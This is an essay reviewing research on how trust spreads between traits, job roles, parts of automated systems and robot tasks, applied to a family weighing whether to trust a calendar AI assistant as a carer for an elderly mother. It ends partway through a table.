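People weigh evidence about a colleague's competence differently from evidence about their integrity. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues draw on an account by Reeder and Brewer (1979) of which behaviour people find diagnostic, or informative about what someone is like. According to this account, people assume that a competent person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an incompetent person can only perform badly. They therefore take one success as a reliable sign of competence and readily excuse one failure. They also assume that an honest person will not cheat in any situation, while a dishonest person will behave honestly when it pays or when somebody is watching, so one theft convinces them that someone is dishonest, but they give little weight to one honest act. Kim and colleagues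 give the examples of someone who is considered a home run hitter after a single home run, even if he strikes out afterwards, and someone who is considered an embezzler after a single embezzlement, even if she never steals again.

It can be reasonable to give more weight to success than to failure when judging competence, but more to bad behaviour than to good when judging honesty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an employer thinks a new accountant is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and gives her a very hard case that half of competent accountants would solve but only 1 per cent of incompetent ones would. If she solves it, the chance that she is competent rises from 50 to 98 per cent. If she fails, it falls only to 34 per cent. Now suppose the employer is equally unsure whether she is honest, and leaves her alone with the cash box. An honest accountant would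 steal from it 1 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 30 per cent. If she steals, the chance that she is honest falls from 50 to 3 per cent, but if she doesn't, it rises only to 59 per cent.

The figures for competence apply only when the task is hard. If competent accountants add up a column correctly 99 per cent of the time and incompetent ones 70 per cent, one mistake is as strong a sign of incompetence as the theft was of dishonesty, and the employer learns as little from one correct answer as from the untouched cash box. Most of a scheduler's work is closer to adding up a column than to solving a hard case.

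Reeder and Brewer's account covers how strongly an act counts as evidence of a trait, but not how many roles the trait affects. It can be combined with the idea that skill is specific to a domain while integrity is more general. A dishonest act is then strong evidence about a trait that matters in almost every role, so the loss of trust should carry over widely. Brilliant work is also strong evidence, but about a skill that matters in far fewer roles. Failure at a hard task is weak evidence about a similarly narrow skill, so it should do the least damage to trust in other roles. On this reasoning, a person should lose trust across roles more easily than gain it.

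### Apology and denial

Kim and colleagues used this asymmetry to predict how an accused person could best regain trust. An apology admits guilt, which should lower trust, but it also signals that the person means to do better. They expected the signal to outweigh the admission when the fault was incompetence, because people can believe that the person will perform competently next time. They expected denial to work better when the fault was dishonesty, because admitting it would lower trust more than the signal could raise it.

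They tested this with a filmed job interview. Participants played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a recruiter tell the applicant that staff at her previous employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version, they alleged that she did not know the tax code well enough, and in the other, that she had done it deliberately. The applicant then either admitted responsibility, apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics.

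In a pilot study, 71 undergraduates rated their trust in the applicant just before and just after the accusation, to which she did not reply. In the main experiment, 200 business students rated her only after she had replied. The table gives the average ratings out of seven, with higher ratings being more favourable.

| Accusation | Moment of rating | Competence | Integrity | Likelihood of hiring |
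|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the tax code | Before accusation (pilot) | 5.64 | 5.32 | 5.28 |
| | After accusation (pilot) | 2.68 | 3.51 | 3.26 |
| | After apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| | After denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Misfiled deliberately | Before accusation (pilot) | 5.57 | 5.11 | 4.84 |
| | After accusation (pilot) | 3.68 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| | After apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
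| | After denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

As predicted, participants were more willing to hire her if she denied the deliberate offence than if she apologised for it, but more willing to hire her if she apologised for ignorance of the tax code than if she denied it. The difference was larger for the deliberate offence. When participants decided how much responsibility to give her, apologising for ignorance and denying it both averaged 3.04. The type of reply also made no reliable difference to how competent they thought she was.

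The pilot is perhaps more relevant to carry-over, because each accusation damaged both grounds for trust, and by similar amounts. The accusation of ignorance lowered the rating of her integrity by 1.81 points, and the accusation of dishonesty lowered the rating of her competence by 1.89. This is not what one would expect if only dishonesty had wide effects. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants may have wondered what else was about to come out, because the film stopped immediately after the accusation. The damage was much narrower once she had replied. Participants who heard her apologise for deliberate misfiling thought her very competent and not at all honest. Those who heard her apologise for ignorance gave her integrity the same rating as the pilot group had given it before the accusation. The two groups were different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that observers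 can limit their distrust to the failing itself when they have some explanation of it.

A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the State Board of Public Accountancy that she was guilty or innocent. Matching the reply to the accusation still worked better on four of the five measures. Denying a failure of skill could also make her seem dishonest. When the board found her guilty of the error that came from ignorance, participants who had heard her apologise gave her 4.60 for integrity, while those who had heard her deny it gave her 2.62, about the same as her rating for deliberate misfiling. If people expect dishonesty to matter in every role, lying about a mistake could reduce trust in someone even for jobs to which the mistake itself was irrelevant.

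When the board found that she had misfiled the tax return deliberately, participants rated her integrity about the same whether she had falsely denied it (2.72) or apologised (2.63), but they were less willing to hire her after a denial (2.82 against 4.07). The return was the same in every version, so how far a manager trusts a colleague in future may depend on whether the manager judges the same act careless or dishonest.

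None of this tested a change of role. The applicant had prepared tax returns for one firm and wanted to do the same for another. One of the five questions about her responsibilities was whether participants would let her train junior accountants. That is closer to a new role, but the researchers averaged the answers with those to questions about clients and autonomy. The participants were also judging a stranger on film, so they had no good experience with her to weigh against the accusation.

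A small change to the experiment would test whether trust carries over between roles. Half the participants could consider the accountant for the tax post, and half for a post running the firm's day nursery. Each half would need a control group that heard no accusation, because people might doubt an accountant's skill with toddlers anyway. If judgments of integrity carry over and judgments of skill do not, an accusation that she didn't know the tax code should lower trust in her as an accountant but barely affect trust in her at the nursery. An accusation that she misfiled deliberately should lower trust in her in both roles.

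### From selling to managing

Economists have studied actual changes of role in much larger samples. The Peter Principle, which Peter and Hull proposed in a satirical book in 1969, holds that organisations promote people for excelling at their current job until they reach one they cannot do. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested a version of it with records of 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011. The firms promoted 1,553 of these workers to management. Such a promotion changes a person's social role as well as their tasks, since a sales worker finds clients and closes deals, while a sales manager sets quotas, assigns territories, coaches a team and answers for its results.

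A manager can look good simply because she has inherited a good team. To avoid this, Benson and colleagues compared how the same sales workers did under different managers. They modelled a worker's monthly sales, on a logarithmic scale, as the sum of several parts:

log sales = worker's own level + manager's effect + conditions at the firm that month + effect of experience + remainder

A manager's effect is high if people regularly sell more when they move to her and less when they leave her. The researchers treated this effect as her quality as a manager, and could estimate it for 1,054 of the people the firms had promoted.

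Firms were much more likely to promote workers with high sales. Yet among those who became managers, the ones with higher earlier sales tended to be worse at managing. The choice of whom to promote could produce this pattern by itself, even if good sellers were no worse at managing than other workers. For example, a firm might have four workers, one good at both selling and managing, one only at selling, one only at managing and one at neither. Selling and managing are unrelated in this group. If the firm promotes everyone except the worker who is good at neither, the one poor seller it promotes is a good manager, but only one of the two good sellers is, so selling well appears to go with managing badly among the new managers.

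Benson and colleagues therefore looked at workers who only just won promotion. To find them, they used months in which a firm was promoting unusually many people elsewhere, because some workers promoted in those months would otherwise have missed out. If firms applied one standard of managerial talent to everyone, strong and weak sellers at this margin should have made equally good managers. The strong sellers were worse managers, which suggests that firms had lowered the standard for them. The researchers also tested whether lucky sales that did not last, the way firms matched managers to teams, or top sellers turning down promotion explained the result, and found that they did not.

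They estimated that a policy aimed only at choosing good managers would have raised average managerial quality by 30 per cent. It would have given less weight to sales and more to collaboration, which they measured by how many colleagues shared the credit for a worker's sales. Workers who had collaborated more became better managers, but firms did not consistently promote them for it. A record in one role can therefore contain useful evidence about performance in the next, though perhaps not in the measure that gets the most attention.

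The study can't show how well success in selling predicts success in managing across all sales workers, because 96 per cent of them never had the chance to manage. The same problem could affect the correlation *r* that a family would need to judge how much a year of calendar-keeping should count. If researchers measured *r* only among assistants that companies had already selected for both jobs, they could get a low or even negative figure, for the same reason as in the firm with four workers.

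Promoting a star seller doesn't prove that a firm trusts her to manage or believes that skill at selling carries over to managing. Benson and colleagues point out that promotion is also a reward, and that the prospect of it makes everyone else work harder. A firm might knowingly accept a mediocre manager to get that extra effort. Marginal Revolution's *The Peter Principle and exploiting overconfident workers* (2025) describes a more cynical explanation by Fahn and Klein, in which firms promote overconfident workers and compensate them partly with promises of a future career that they will probably never have.

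Some evidence suggests firms know that success in one job may not carry over to another. When choosing managers, they gave less weight to sales, and more to collaboration, if the new manager would lead a large team and a bad choice would do more harm. They also gave less weight to sales where commission already rewarded it well. Benson and colleagues cite an earlier study of a single bank, Grabner and Moers (2013), which found that the bank put less weight on current performance when the new job involved different tasks. These firms seem to have treated an employee's record much as Mayer and colleagues would advise, though the researchers observed whom the firms promoted, which is closer to reliance than to trust.

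### What applies to an AI system

Some of this reasoning applies to AI only if people's assumptions about one another also hold for machines. In Reeder and Brewer's account, people excuse a capable colleague's failure because she may have been tired or not trying, and they take her success at a hard task as a sign that she can do easier ones. An assistant does not get tired, and tasks that are easier for a person may not be easier for it. It might summarise a medical paper well and then miss that two entries on the mother's medication list are the same drug under different names. A family that judges it like a clever colleague could therefore be too impressed by a success and too ready to forgive an error.

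In McAllister's account of affective trust, help beyond the job is good evidence of care because the colleague chose to give it. If an assistant that was only supposed to read out the mother's appointments asks how she slept, the family may also take the question as a sign of care, but the company may have designed it to ask.

Apologies also work differently when they come from an AI assistant. The applicant in the experiment could keep her promise not to repeat her mistake, but an assistant that apologises for a missed appointment may be unable to change how it handles the next one, so the company's apology is the one that matters. Fuoli and colleagues (2017) note that specialists in crisis communication have generally recommended apology for restoring a company's image, whereas the experiments on trust between people favour denial when the charge is deliberate abuse. A company facing such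 a charge therefore has a reason to deny it, which gives a family reason to look for evidence beyond what the company says.

The best defence of promoting star sellers is that the hope of promotion keeps sales staff working, so a firm may accept a worse manager in exchange. This defence does not apply to an AI calendar assistant, which does not schedule appointments better in the hope of becoming a carer. If a family makes it a carer as a reward for its scheduling, they gain nothing to offset the harm if it does the new job badly.

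People also carry a reputation and legal responsibilities from one job to the next. The applicant's old colleagues could warn her new employer about her. In the version where the board found her guilty, it put the violation on her record and said it would reconsider her licence if there were another. She is the same person at both firms and has a career to protect, so her conduct at one is evidence of how she may act at the other. An AI assistant has no career to protect, and after an update it may not be the same system. Its maker has a reputation and can face legal claims, but these may not be tied to a particular version of the software.

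Above all, people in high-stakes jobs seldom have to rely on trust carrying over from another role, because they can show training and licences. McAllister did not find that colleagues with better credentials received more cognitive trust, but he recorded only whether they had studied beyond a first degree, and they already worked with the people who rated them. A hospital hiring a nurse asks for a nursing qualification, and an accountant's record of honesty might at most help her get a place on a nursing course. Whatever rules governments may adopt for AI, the family's assistant can start its new role as soon as somebody asks it to sit with the mother, and a year of handling appointments correctly may be the only evidence the family has for trusting it.

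## Experiments with several automated aids in one system

Researchers can make one automated part of a machine fail while the others work perfectly, then measure whether people lose trust in the parts that still work. Psychologists have done this with factory controls, aircraft gauges, drones and the lights in a smart home. Participants supervise the machine throughout, and no part of it becomes anyone's adviser or carer, so these experiments vary the component but not the social role. The results can help a family judge how much one mistake by their assistant, such as double-booking the dentist, is likely to lower their trust in its other work.

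Researchers distinguish component-specific trust, where a person judges each part of a system on its own record, from system-wide trust, where the person treats the parts as one unit, so that experience with one changes their trust in all of them. System-wide trust can be appropriate. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, point out that a processing plant may be safe only when every subsystem works. In that case, an operator is right to stop using all of them after one fault.

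### A pasteurisation plant

The early evidence favoured component-specific trust. Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or automatically. One subsystem occasionally failed to act, while the other two performed perfectly. According to Lopez and colleagues' summary, trust in one subsystem could change independently of trust in the others.

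Lee's doctoral work on the plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), helps to explain how the operators managed this. In four experiments, Lee found that a fault affected trust over several trials instead of all at once, and that operators more often checked the automation they distrusted. This checking would have given them more evidence about the suspect controller. They could also take over one subsystem by hand without giving up automation elsewhere.

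Operators' use of the three controllers depended on more than trust. A model that combined trust, operators' confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in use. The biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. An operator might therefore keep using a controller she distrusts because she thinks she would do worse herself.

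### From two gauges to eight

Keller and Rice (2009) reached the opposite conclusion with a different task. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, they asked 36 people to monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a tracking task. Each gauge had an automated aid that advised whether something was wrong, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the system's reliability rather than judge each aid separately.

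Researchers call the resulting loss of trust in a reliable part the pull-down effect. Suppose one aid is right 100 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent, and a participant averages their reliability. She will treat both as 87.5 per cent reliable, so she will trust the good aid too little and the bad one too much. A family that averages this way would become more suspicious of a good calendar because of bad medical advice, but would also take the medical advice too seriously because of the calendar.

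The early work used only two gauges, so the faulty aid was half of the system. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) mention this as a limitation in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, along with the small sample from one university. To make the faulty aid a smaller part of the system, Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges. They also dropped the tracking task in case it had left participants too busy to tell the aids apart. Trust still spread across the system. According to Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust in Aircraft*, this happened even when participants had accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, likewise found that information and feedback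 improved performance on four gauges, but how often people agreed with the aids still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight. The first aid was 70 per cent reliable and the other seven were perfect. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, report that the faulty aid still affected how people used the perfect ones, even though the eight aids averaged 96.25 per cent reliability. The faulty aid gave some participants false alarms, reporting failures that had not happened, and missed real failures for others. False alarms reduced dependence on the perfect aids more than misses did, both when those aids reported a failure and when they reported that all was well.

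Averaging alone cannot explain this difference, because the faulty aid was 70 per cent reliable in both versions. The difference may arise because people notice a false alarm more easily than a missed failure. The type of error that reduces trust most may therefore not be the most dangerous. If an assistant rings the son at work about a fall that never happened, he may begin to doubt its calendar as well, whereas he may not learn for hours that it missed a real fall.

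More recent work with drones also supports the pull-down effect. In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones flying to their destinations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. The study compared drones with 60 and 90 per cent reliability, and false alarms with misses. A drone with low reliability made participants trust and use a perfectly reliable drone less.

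Several attempts to prevent the effect have only partly worked. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) gave participants feedback on every component. Participants stopped trusting all the components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones. Kluck and colleagues (2018) gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, but trust remained system-wide. Participants presumably noticed the differences but may still have thought of each as just another drone.

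### How far trust falls

In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), participants searched a building for people and bombs using video from ground robots, with recommendations from two aids. Ross described the aids as two humans, two robots of the same type or two robots of different types. The study compared a good aid paired with a poor one to a pair of good aids.

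Participants agreed with the good robot 85 per cent of the time when its partner was also good, whether or not the two robots were of the same type. When its partner was poor, they agreed with it 83 per cent of the time if the robots were of the same type and 84 per cent if they were different. Neither drop was statistically significant. Participants agreed with a good human aid 82 per cent of the time when the partner was poor, compared with 83 and 85 per cent for the two aids in the all-good pair. Only the difference between 85 and 82 per cent was significant. The average drops ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 standard deviations. A poor partner thus had some influence, but people could still tell good aids from bad and mostly acted accordingly.

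The survey experiments found larger effects on the trust people report. Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation controlling them had failed. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust). Those who had read about the failure gave lower ratings overall, and in most cases they trusted the other devices almost as little as the masks.

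Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 Americans, and gave another 120 a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. If the groups were about equal in size, the published statistics imply that the failure lowered average trust by about 0.6 standard deviations in the European study, 1.5 in the American flight study and 1.4 in the car study. These averages include the device that failed, so trust in the other devices may have fallen less. It probably did in the American studies, where trust fell much more for some devices than for others.

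In the American studies, the researchers also looked for personal characteristics that predicted the loss of trust. Only negative feelings about automation failing predicted it, accounting for 21 per cent of the variance in lost trust in the other aircraft devices and 18 per cent in the other car devices. Age, sex, income and education had no predictive value. But participants reported their feelings after reading the story and rating the devices, so the failure in the story may have caused some of the negativity.

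Winter and colleagues call it to some extent illogical for passengers to connect the failed masks with the other devices, which seems too harsh. Passengers knew only that the flaps and landing gear were on the same aeroplane and that the same airline was responsible for maintaining them. A failure in one system is weak evidence of poor maintenance, which could affect the rest. The participants in the gauge experiments had less reason to generalise from one aid to another, since some of them had accurate reliability figures for every aid.

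A general-purpose assistant is more like the aeroplane in this respect. Its calendar and its medical advice may both depend on one underlying model, which may misread dates in either. If the family finds that the assistant confused 3 April with 4 March when booking the dentist, they have good reason to check the dates on the mother's prescriptions. They would have much less reason to do so if the assistant had only lost its connection to the dentist's booking system. How much trust should fall depends on the cause of the failure, which participants in the usual experiment have little chance to discover.

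### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people would judge the parts of a system separately if each part had its own voice. They gave 82 students a simulated phone app for setting the lights in four rooms. Students could set the lights themselves with sliders or delegate a room to a voice assistant, which then announced whether it had succeeded. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, while the others had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice.

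In the first 12 trials, the automation worked perfectly in every room. In the next 48, it worked only 60 per cent of the time for the living-room lights but still worked perfectly in the other three rooms. After each block, students rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings and the share of trials in which students delegated the room.

| Room | Voices | Trust before | Trust after | Use before | Use after |
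|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (began to fail) | One | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| | Four | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Bedroom | One | 45 | 68 | 35% | 51% |
| | Four | 46 | 42 | 38% | 35% |
| Kitchen | One | 46 | 65 | 34% | 52% |
| | Four | 45 | 43 | 36% | 35% |
| Dining room | One | 46 | 63 | 34% | 50% |
| | Four | 44 | 41 | 35% | 34% |

Trust in the living room fell in both groups. With four voices, trust in the other rooms hardly changed, which Lopez and colleagues read as component-specific trust. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose. The researchers had expected the failing room to affect trust in the others in this group, but earlier studies had mostly found that a faulty part lowers trust in the others.

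The study found no reliable effect of the number of voices on how often students delegated, but average use followed much the same pattern as average trust. In the one-voice group, use of the three working rooms rose from about a third of trials to a half, while in the four-voice group it did not rise. The study therefore does not rule out an effect on use.

Lopez and colleagues treat the rise in trust as a sign of system-wide trust, because students' opinions of the bedroom changed when only the living room became less reliable. They also consider that students may have been correcting a rating that had been too low. Trust had averaged only about 45 when every room was perfect. By then, students had delegated each room about four times out of 12, and they may have been waiting for more evidence. If so, it is unclear why trust did not rise in the four-voice group, which also had 48 more trials.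 Part of the reason may be that these students delegated less, using the bedroom assistant about 17 times on average in the second block, compared with about 24 in the one-voice group.

The experiment did not test another possible explanation, that admitting a failure made the assistant seem more honest. When the living-room lights failed, the assistant said so. With one voice, the same assistant also reported success in the bedroom, so its honesty about the living room could have made its other reports more believable. With four voices, only the living-room assistant would have seemed more honest. If this happened, students who heard one voice lost trust in the assistant's ability in one room but gained trust in its integrity in every room. A single question about how accurate the automation was in each room could not separate these two effects.

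Whether such a rise should count as system-wide trust depends on which part of the definition matters more. Experience with one room may well have affected trust in the others, as the definition requires, but the students did not treat the rooms as one unit. After the failures, the one-voice group trusted the bedroom 47 points more than the living room, while the four-voice group trusted it only 18 points more. Someone who gave the whole system a single reliability score, as Keller and Rice describe, would show no gap. It seems better to call the rise a contrast effect, in which the failing room makes the others look good by comparison, and to keep "pull-down" for cases where trust in the working parts falls.

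The distinction also matters because people may react in opposite ways. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises research by Chung and Yang on how people judge one automated teammate in the presence of another. Some participants' judgements moved towards their view of the other teammate (assimilation), some moved away from it (contrast), and some showed no bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast. If one part of a system fails, and five people then lower their trust in a working part by 20 points while five others raise theirs by 20, the average does not change. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that everyone had judged the working part on its own record.

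A contrast effect in the trust people report may not extend to their behavior. In Ross's experiment, participants rated the good human aid as more trustworthy when it was paired with a poor aid, yet they agreed with it slightly less often. Similarly, a son might say that a bad medical answer made him appreciate how reliable the calendar is, but still start checking the calendar more often.

The number of voices also affects whether a change in trust from one room to another counts as carry-over. One assistant running four rooms is a single system doing four similar tasks, so the change would be carry-over. Four assistants with different names are closer to four systems, so the change would be spillover between them, even if the same software controls all the lights. In either case, little was at risk. The students adjusted simulated lights without time pressure, faced no penalty for mistakes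 and were very confident that they could manage without help.

### Fighter pilots and robot swarms

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public with no experience of the system. For *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (2024), Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested people with far more relevant experience. Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator, each pilot commanding four uncrewed aircraft (Dolan, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, 2024). In four of the missions, one aircraft made an error.

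In Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the faulty aircraft lagged behind in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one of the four aircraft to strike a valuable ground target, so the researchers had a measure of reliance as well as a trust rating. In some missions, all four aircraft were of one type, and in others, two were of a type called Snake and two of a type called Lion.

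The faulty aircraft did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, though the pilots had to make more mental effort. Mixing the two types made no significant difference either. Lyons told Dolan that this surprised him, but that the missions may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the type. He also stressed that the sample was small and that the study needed to be replicated.

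With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect. A simple comparison of each pilot's ratings with and without a faulty aircraft nearby would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average drop of about 0.85 standard deviations of the individual changes. Ross found much smaller drops in agreement, although on a somewhat different scale. The error was also mild, since an aircraft that briefly falls behind and recovers is much less faulty than an aid that is wrong on 30 or 40 per cent of occasions. The pilots may have been better than students at telling the aircraft apart, or the fault may have been too small to make them doubt the other aircraft.

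An experiment with a robot swarm offers only weak evidence against system-wide trust. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021) had 23 people help a simulated swarm of 256 robots search for targets. One minute into each trial, between 5 and 50 per cent of the robots failed. The share that failed had no significant effect on how trustworthy people thought the swarm was, on their intention to rely on it or on how quickly they intervened. But the pandemic had cut recruitment short, and Hamdan and colleagues say the study lacked statistical power. The swarm's average trustworthiness rating was lower when half the robots failed (3.09 out of five) than when 5 per cent did (3.67). In an earlier experiment by Capiola and colleagues (2020), people who only watched recordings of a swarm were less willing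 to rely on it when more of its robots failed.

These experiments do not directly test the pull-down effect, because participants rated the swarm as a whole and not the robots that still worked. A swarm that has lost half its robots may be less capable, so lower trust in it could be well calibrated. To find a pull-down effect, researchers would have to ask about the working robots separately.

### Expertise, workload and time

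Expertise could explain why the pilots' trust stayed component-specific, but the evidence is weak. Lopez and colleagues count a 2019 study by Foroughi and colleagues among those that found a pull-down effect, even though its participants were military cadets who may already have known something about the automation. The fighter pilots had much more experience, but mostly in flying aircraft rather than supervising these particular ones. Nobody gave students and pilots the same task, so the different results could also come from the simulator or the faults.

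Workload is another possible explanation. Lopez and colleagues note that many of the studies that found a pull-down effect gave people a hard main task, a second task or little time. Busy operators may not have enough attention to track each aid separately. Yet Rice and Geels found system-wide trust without a second task, and the pilots showed no significant pull-down in a demanding cockpit. High workload may make system-wide trust more likely, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient. Bean, Rice and Keller (2011) found that people who adopted system-wide trust in a flight simulation did worse with all the subsystems, including the reliable ones.

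Length of exposure fits the results better. Most of these experiments gave people about an hour or less with the system. Lopez and colleagues identify only three that ran over several days, the two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000). All three found evidence of component-specific trust. People may begin with a general impression of the system and form separate judgments of each part as they see more of it. The pilots fit this explanation less well, since they flew only six missions, and three studies are too few to confirm it. Those three studies also differed from the gauge experiments in other ways. For example, the controllers in the pasteurisation plant looked after different subsystems, whereas the aids in the gauge experiments all did the same job on similar dials. A direct test would keep the task the same and measure trust in each part every day for several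 weeks.

Time may help people judge the parts of a system separately, but only the parts they have used. After a year, the family may know that the assistant is good with school events and bad with time zones, and trust it accordingly. When they first ask it to watch over the mother, they have no record of how well it does that to weigh against its record with the calendar. In this respect they are more like the airline passengers, who had to decide what a failed oxygen mask meant for landing gear they had never seen, than the operators of the pasteurisation plant, who could watch all three controllers at work.

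## Experiments with robots and devices that change task or setting

Robotics researchers have had people watch a robot do one job and then judge whether it could do another. These people are closer to the family's position than people supervising several gauges are, because they haven't yet seen the robot do the second job. Most of these experiments change only the task. Some also change the setting or the machine, and one comes close to changing the social role.

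### Similar tasks and easier tasks

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, recruited 32 people and ran the same experiment in two domains. In one, participants watched in person as a household robot picked up objects such as an apple or found its way around a mock studio flat. In the other, a self-driving car parked or drove through traffic in virtual reality. Participants first sorted the tasks by category and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to succeed at three of the tasks. After watching it succeed twice or fail twice at tasks of a single category and difficulty, they rated the same three again. The failures were mild, such as the household robot failing to grasp an object or going to the wrong place.

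After the household demonstrations, trust in an unseen task differed from trust in the observed one by an average of 0.28 points if the two were in the same category and 1.78 points if they were not. The driving tasks showed a similar pattern. These gaps may have existed before the demonstrations, since someone might already have thought the robot better at moving than at grasping, so Soh and colleagues also compared each person's ratings before and after. Trust in unseen tasks changed most within the observed category, but it also changed somewhat in the other, which they took as evidence that trust carries over even between dissimilar tasks.

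The evidence that trust carries over between categories is weaker than it looks, because the study measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. Suppose the demonstration had no effect, but half the participants happened to rate a task one point higher the second time and half rated it one point lower. The average change would then be one point rather than zero. No group rated the tasks twice without a demonstration, so some of the change may be this kind of noise. Noise is less likely to explain why trust changed more within a category than between categories, since it should affect both categories about equally. However, sorting the tasks beforehand may have encouraged people to rate each category as a block.

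Trust also depended on the relative difficulty of the tasks. When the car had succeeded, trust in an unseen task differed from trust in the observed one by 1.25 points if the unseen task was easier and by 2.43 if it was harder. The household tasks apparently showed the same pattern, although the paper seems to print their two averages, 0.5 and 2.0, in the wrong order. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, but this result was not statistically significant. One participant who had seen the robot fail to get around a stationary object doubted that it could follow a moving one. Similarly, the son might trust the scheduler as a carer because he finds sitting with his mother easier than juggling appointments, but the order of difficulty may differ for a machine.

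Asking people whether they trust a robot in general does not capture these differences between tasks. Scores on a general trust questionnaire correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in the robot to do tasks of the same category and difficulty as those participants had observed, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in it to do tasks of another category.

### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh and colleagues used their data to build a model of how trust carries over from one task to another. The model gives a separate number for a person's trust in the robot on each task, including tasks the person has never seen it do. Earlier models used a single number for each person's trust in the robot.

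The model converts a short description of a task, such as picking up a lemon, into a list of 50 numbers. Words with similar uses get similar numbers. The model then learns to place each task as a point in a space, so that tasks people trust the robot with to a similar degree are near one another. The household tasks formed separate clusters for picking things up and for moving around. For each person, the model gives every point in the space a value, which it converts into a level of trust between 0 and 1.

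When the robot succeeds at a task, the value rises at that point and also at nearby points, but by less the further away they are. In one version of the model, the similarity of two tasks depends on the distance *d* between them:

similarity = exp(−*d*²)

The similarity is 1 for the same task, 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. After one observation, the value for an unseen task changes by the change for the observed task multiplied by the similarity between the two. If seeing the robot pick up an apple raises the value for that task by 10, the value for picking up a cup, at a distance of 0.5, rises by 7.8, and the value for crossing the room, at a distance of 2, rises by 0.2.

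Similarity here has the same role as the correlation *r* in the formula for how much a record in one role should count. But similarity describes how people's trust in different tasks moves together, so people carry over the right amount of trust only if it matches *r*, which describes how AI systems actually perform.

The distance between two tasks is the same in both directions, so similarity alone cannot explain why trust carries over more readily to easier tasks. The researchers therefore gave the model some imaginary past successes and failures to start from. Trust starts low for tasks that people presume to be hard, and a success at a similar task has to raise it from there. CLeAR NUS, Soh's research group, gives the example of a man called Bob, whose trust in a robot's ability to follow a person rises from 0.64 to about 0.9 after he sees it navigate skilfully.

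To test the model, the researchers left one task at a time out of the training data and predicted how much people trusted the robot to do it. The best version for the household tasks combined a neural network with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.195 for a model that used a single number for trust in the robot across all tasks. Accounting for the task therefore improved predictions modestly.

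The model also has a weakness, because it relies on task descriptions. It predicted that a person's trust in the household robot's ability to "Navigate to the moon" would be 0.83. For the same reason, it would treat a reminder to take a tablet as the same task whether the assistant was a scheduler or a carer. Soh and colleagues note that the model could take in other features, such as the setting. A role's duties and stakes could be added too, but the robot's role never changed in their experiment, so the model could not learn from it how much those matter.

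### When the setting changes too

In *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024) found little carry-over of trust in a robot from one virtual setting to another. Some participants first spent three minutes on a spaceship, telling a robot which damaged tubes to repair with its welder. They then moved to a warehouse with the same robot and rated its capability and their trust in it for ten new tasks, from stacking boxes to welcoming delivery people. They also chose whether to give each task to the robot or do it themselves. A control group went straight to the warehouse.

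The robot worked properly for one spaceship group. It made several mistakes during the tutorial for the other group, which the researchers recruited later for a second study. The table gives the median ratings in the warehouse, out of five.

| Experience on the spaceship | People | Capability, all tasks | Trust, all tasks | Trust to fix broken equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 2 |
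| Robot worked | 26 | 3.60 | 3.40 | 3.5 |
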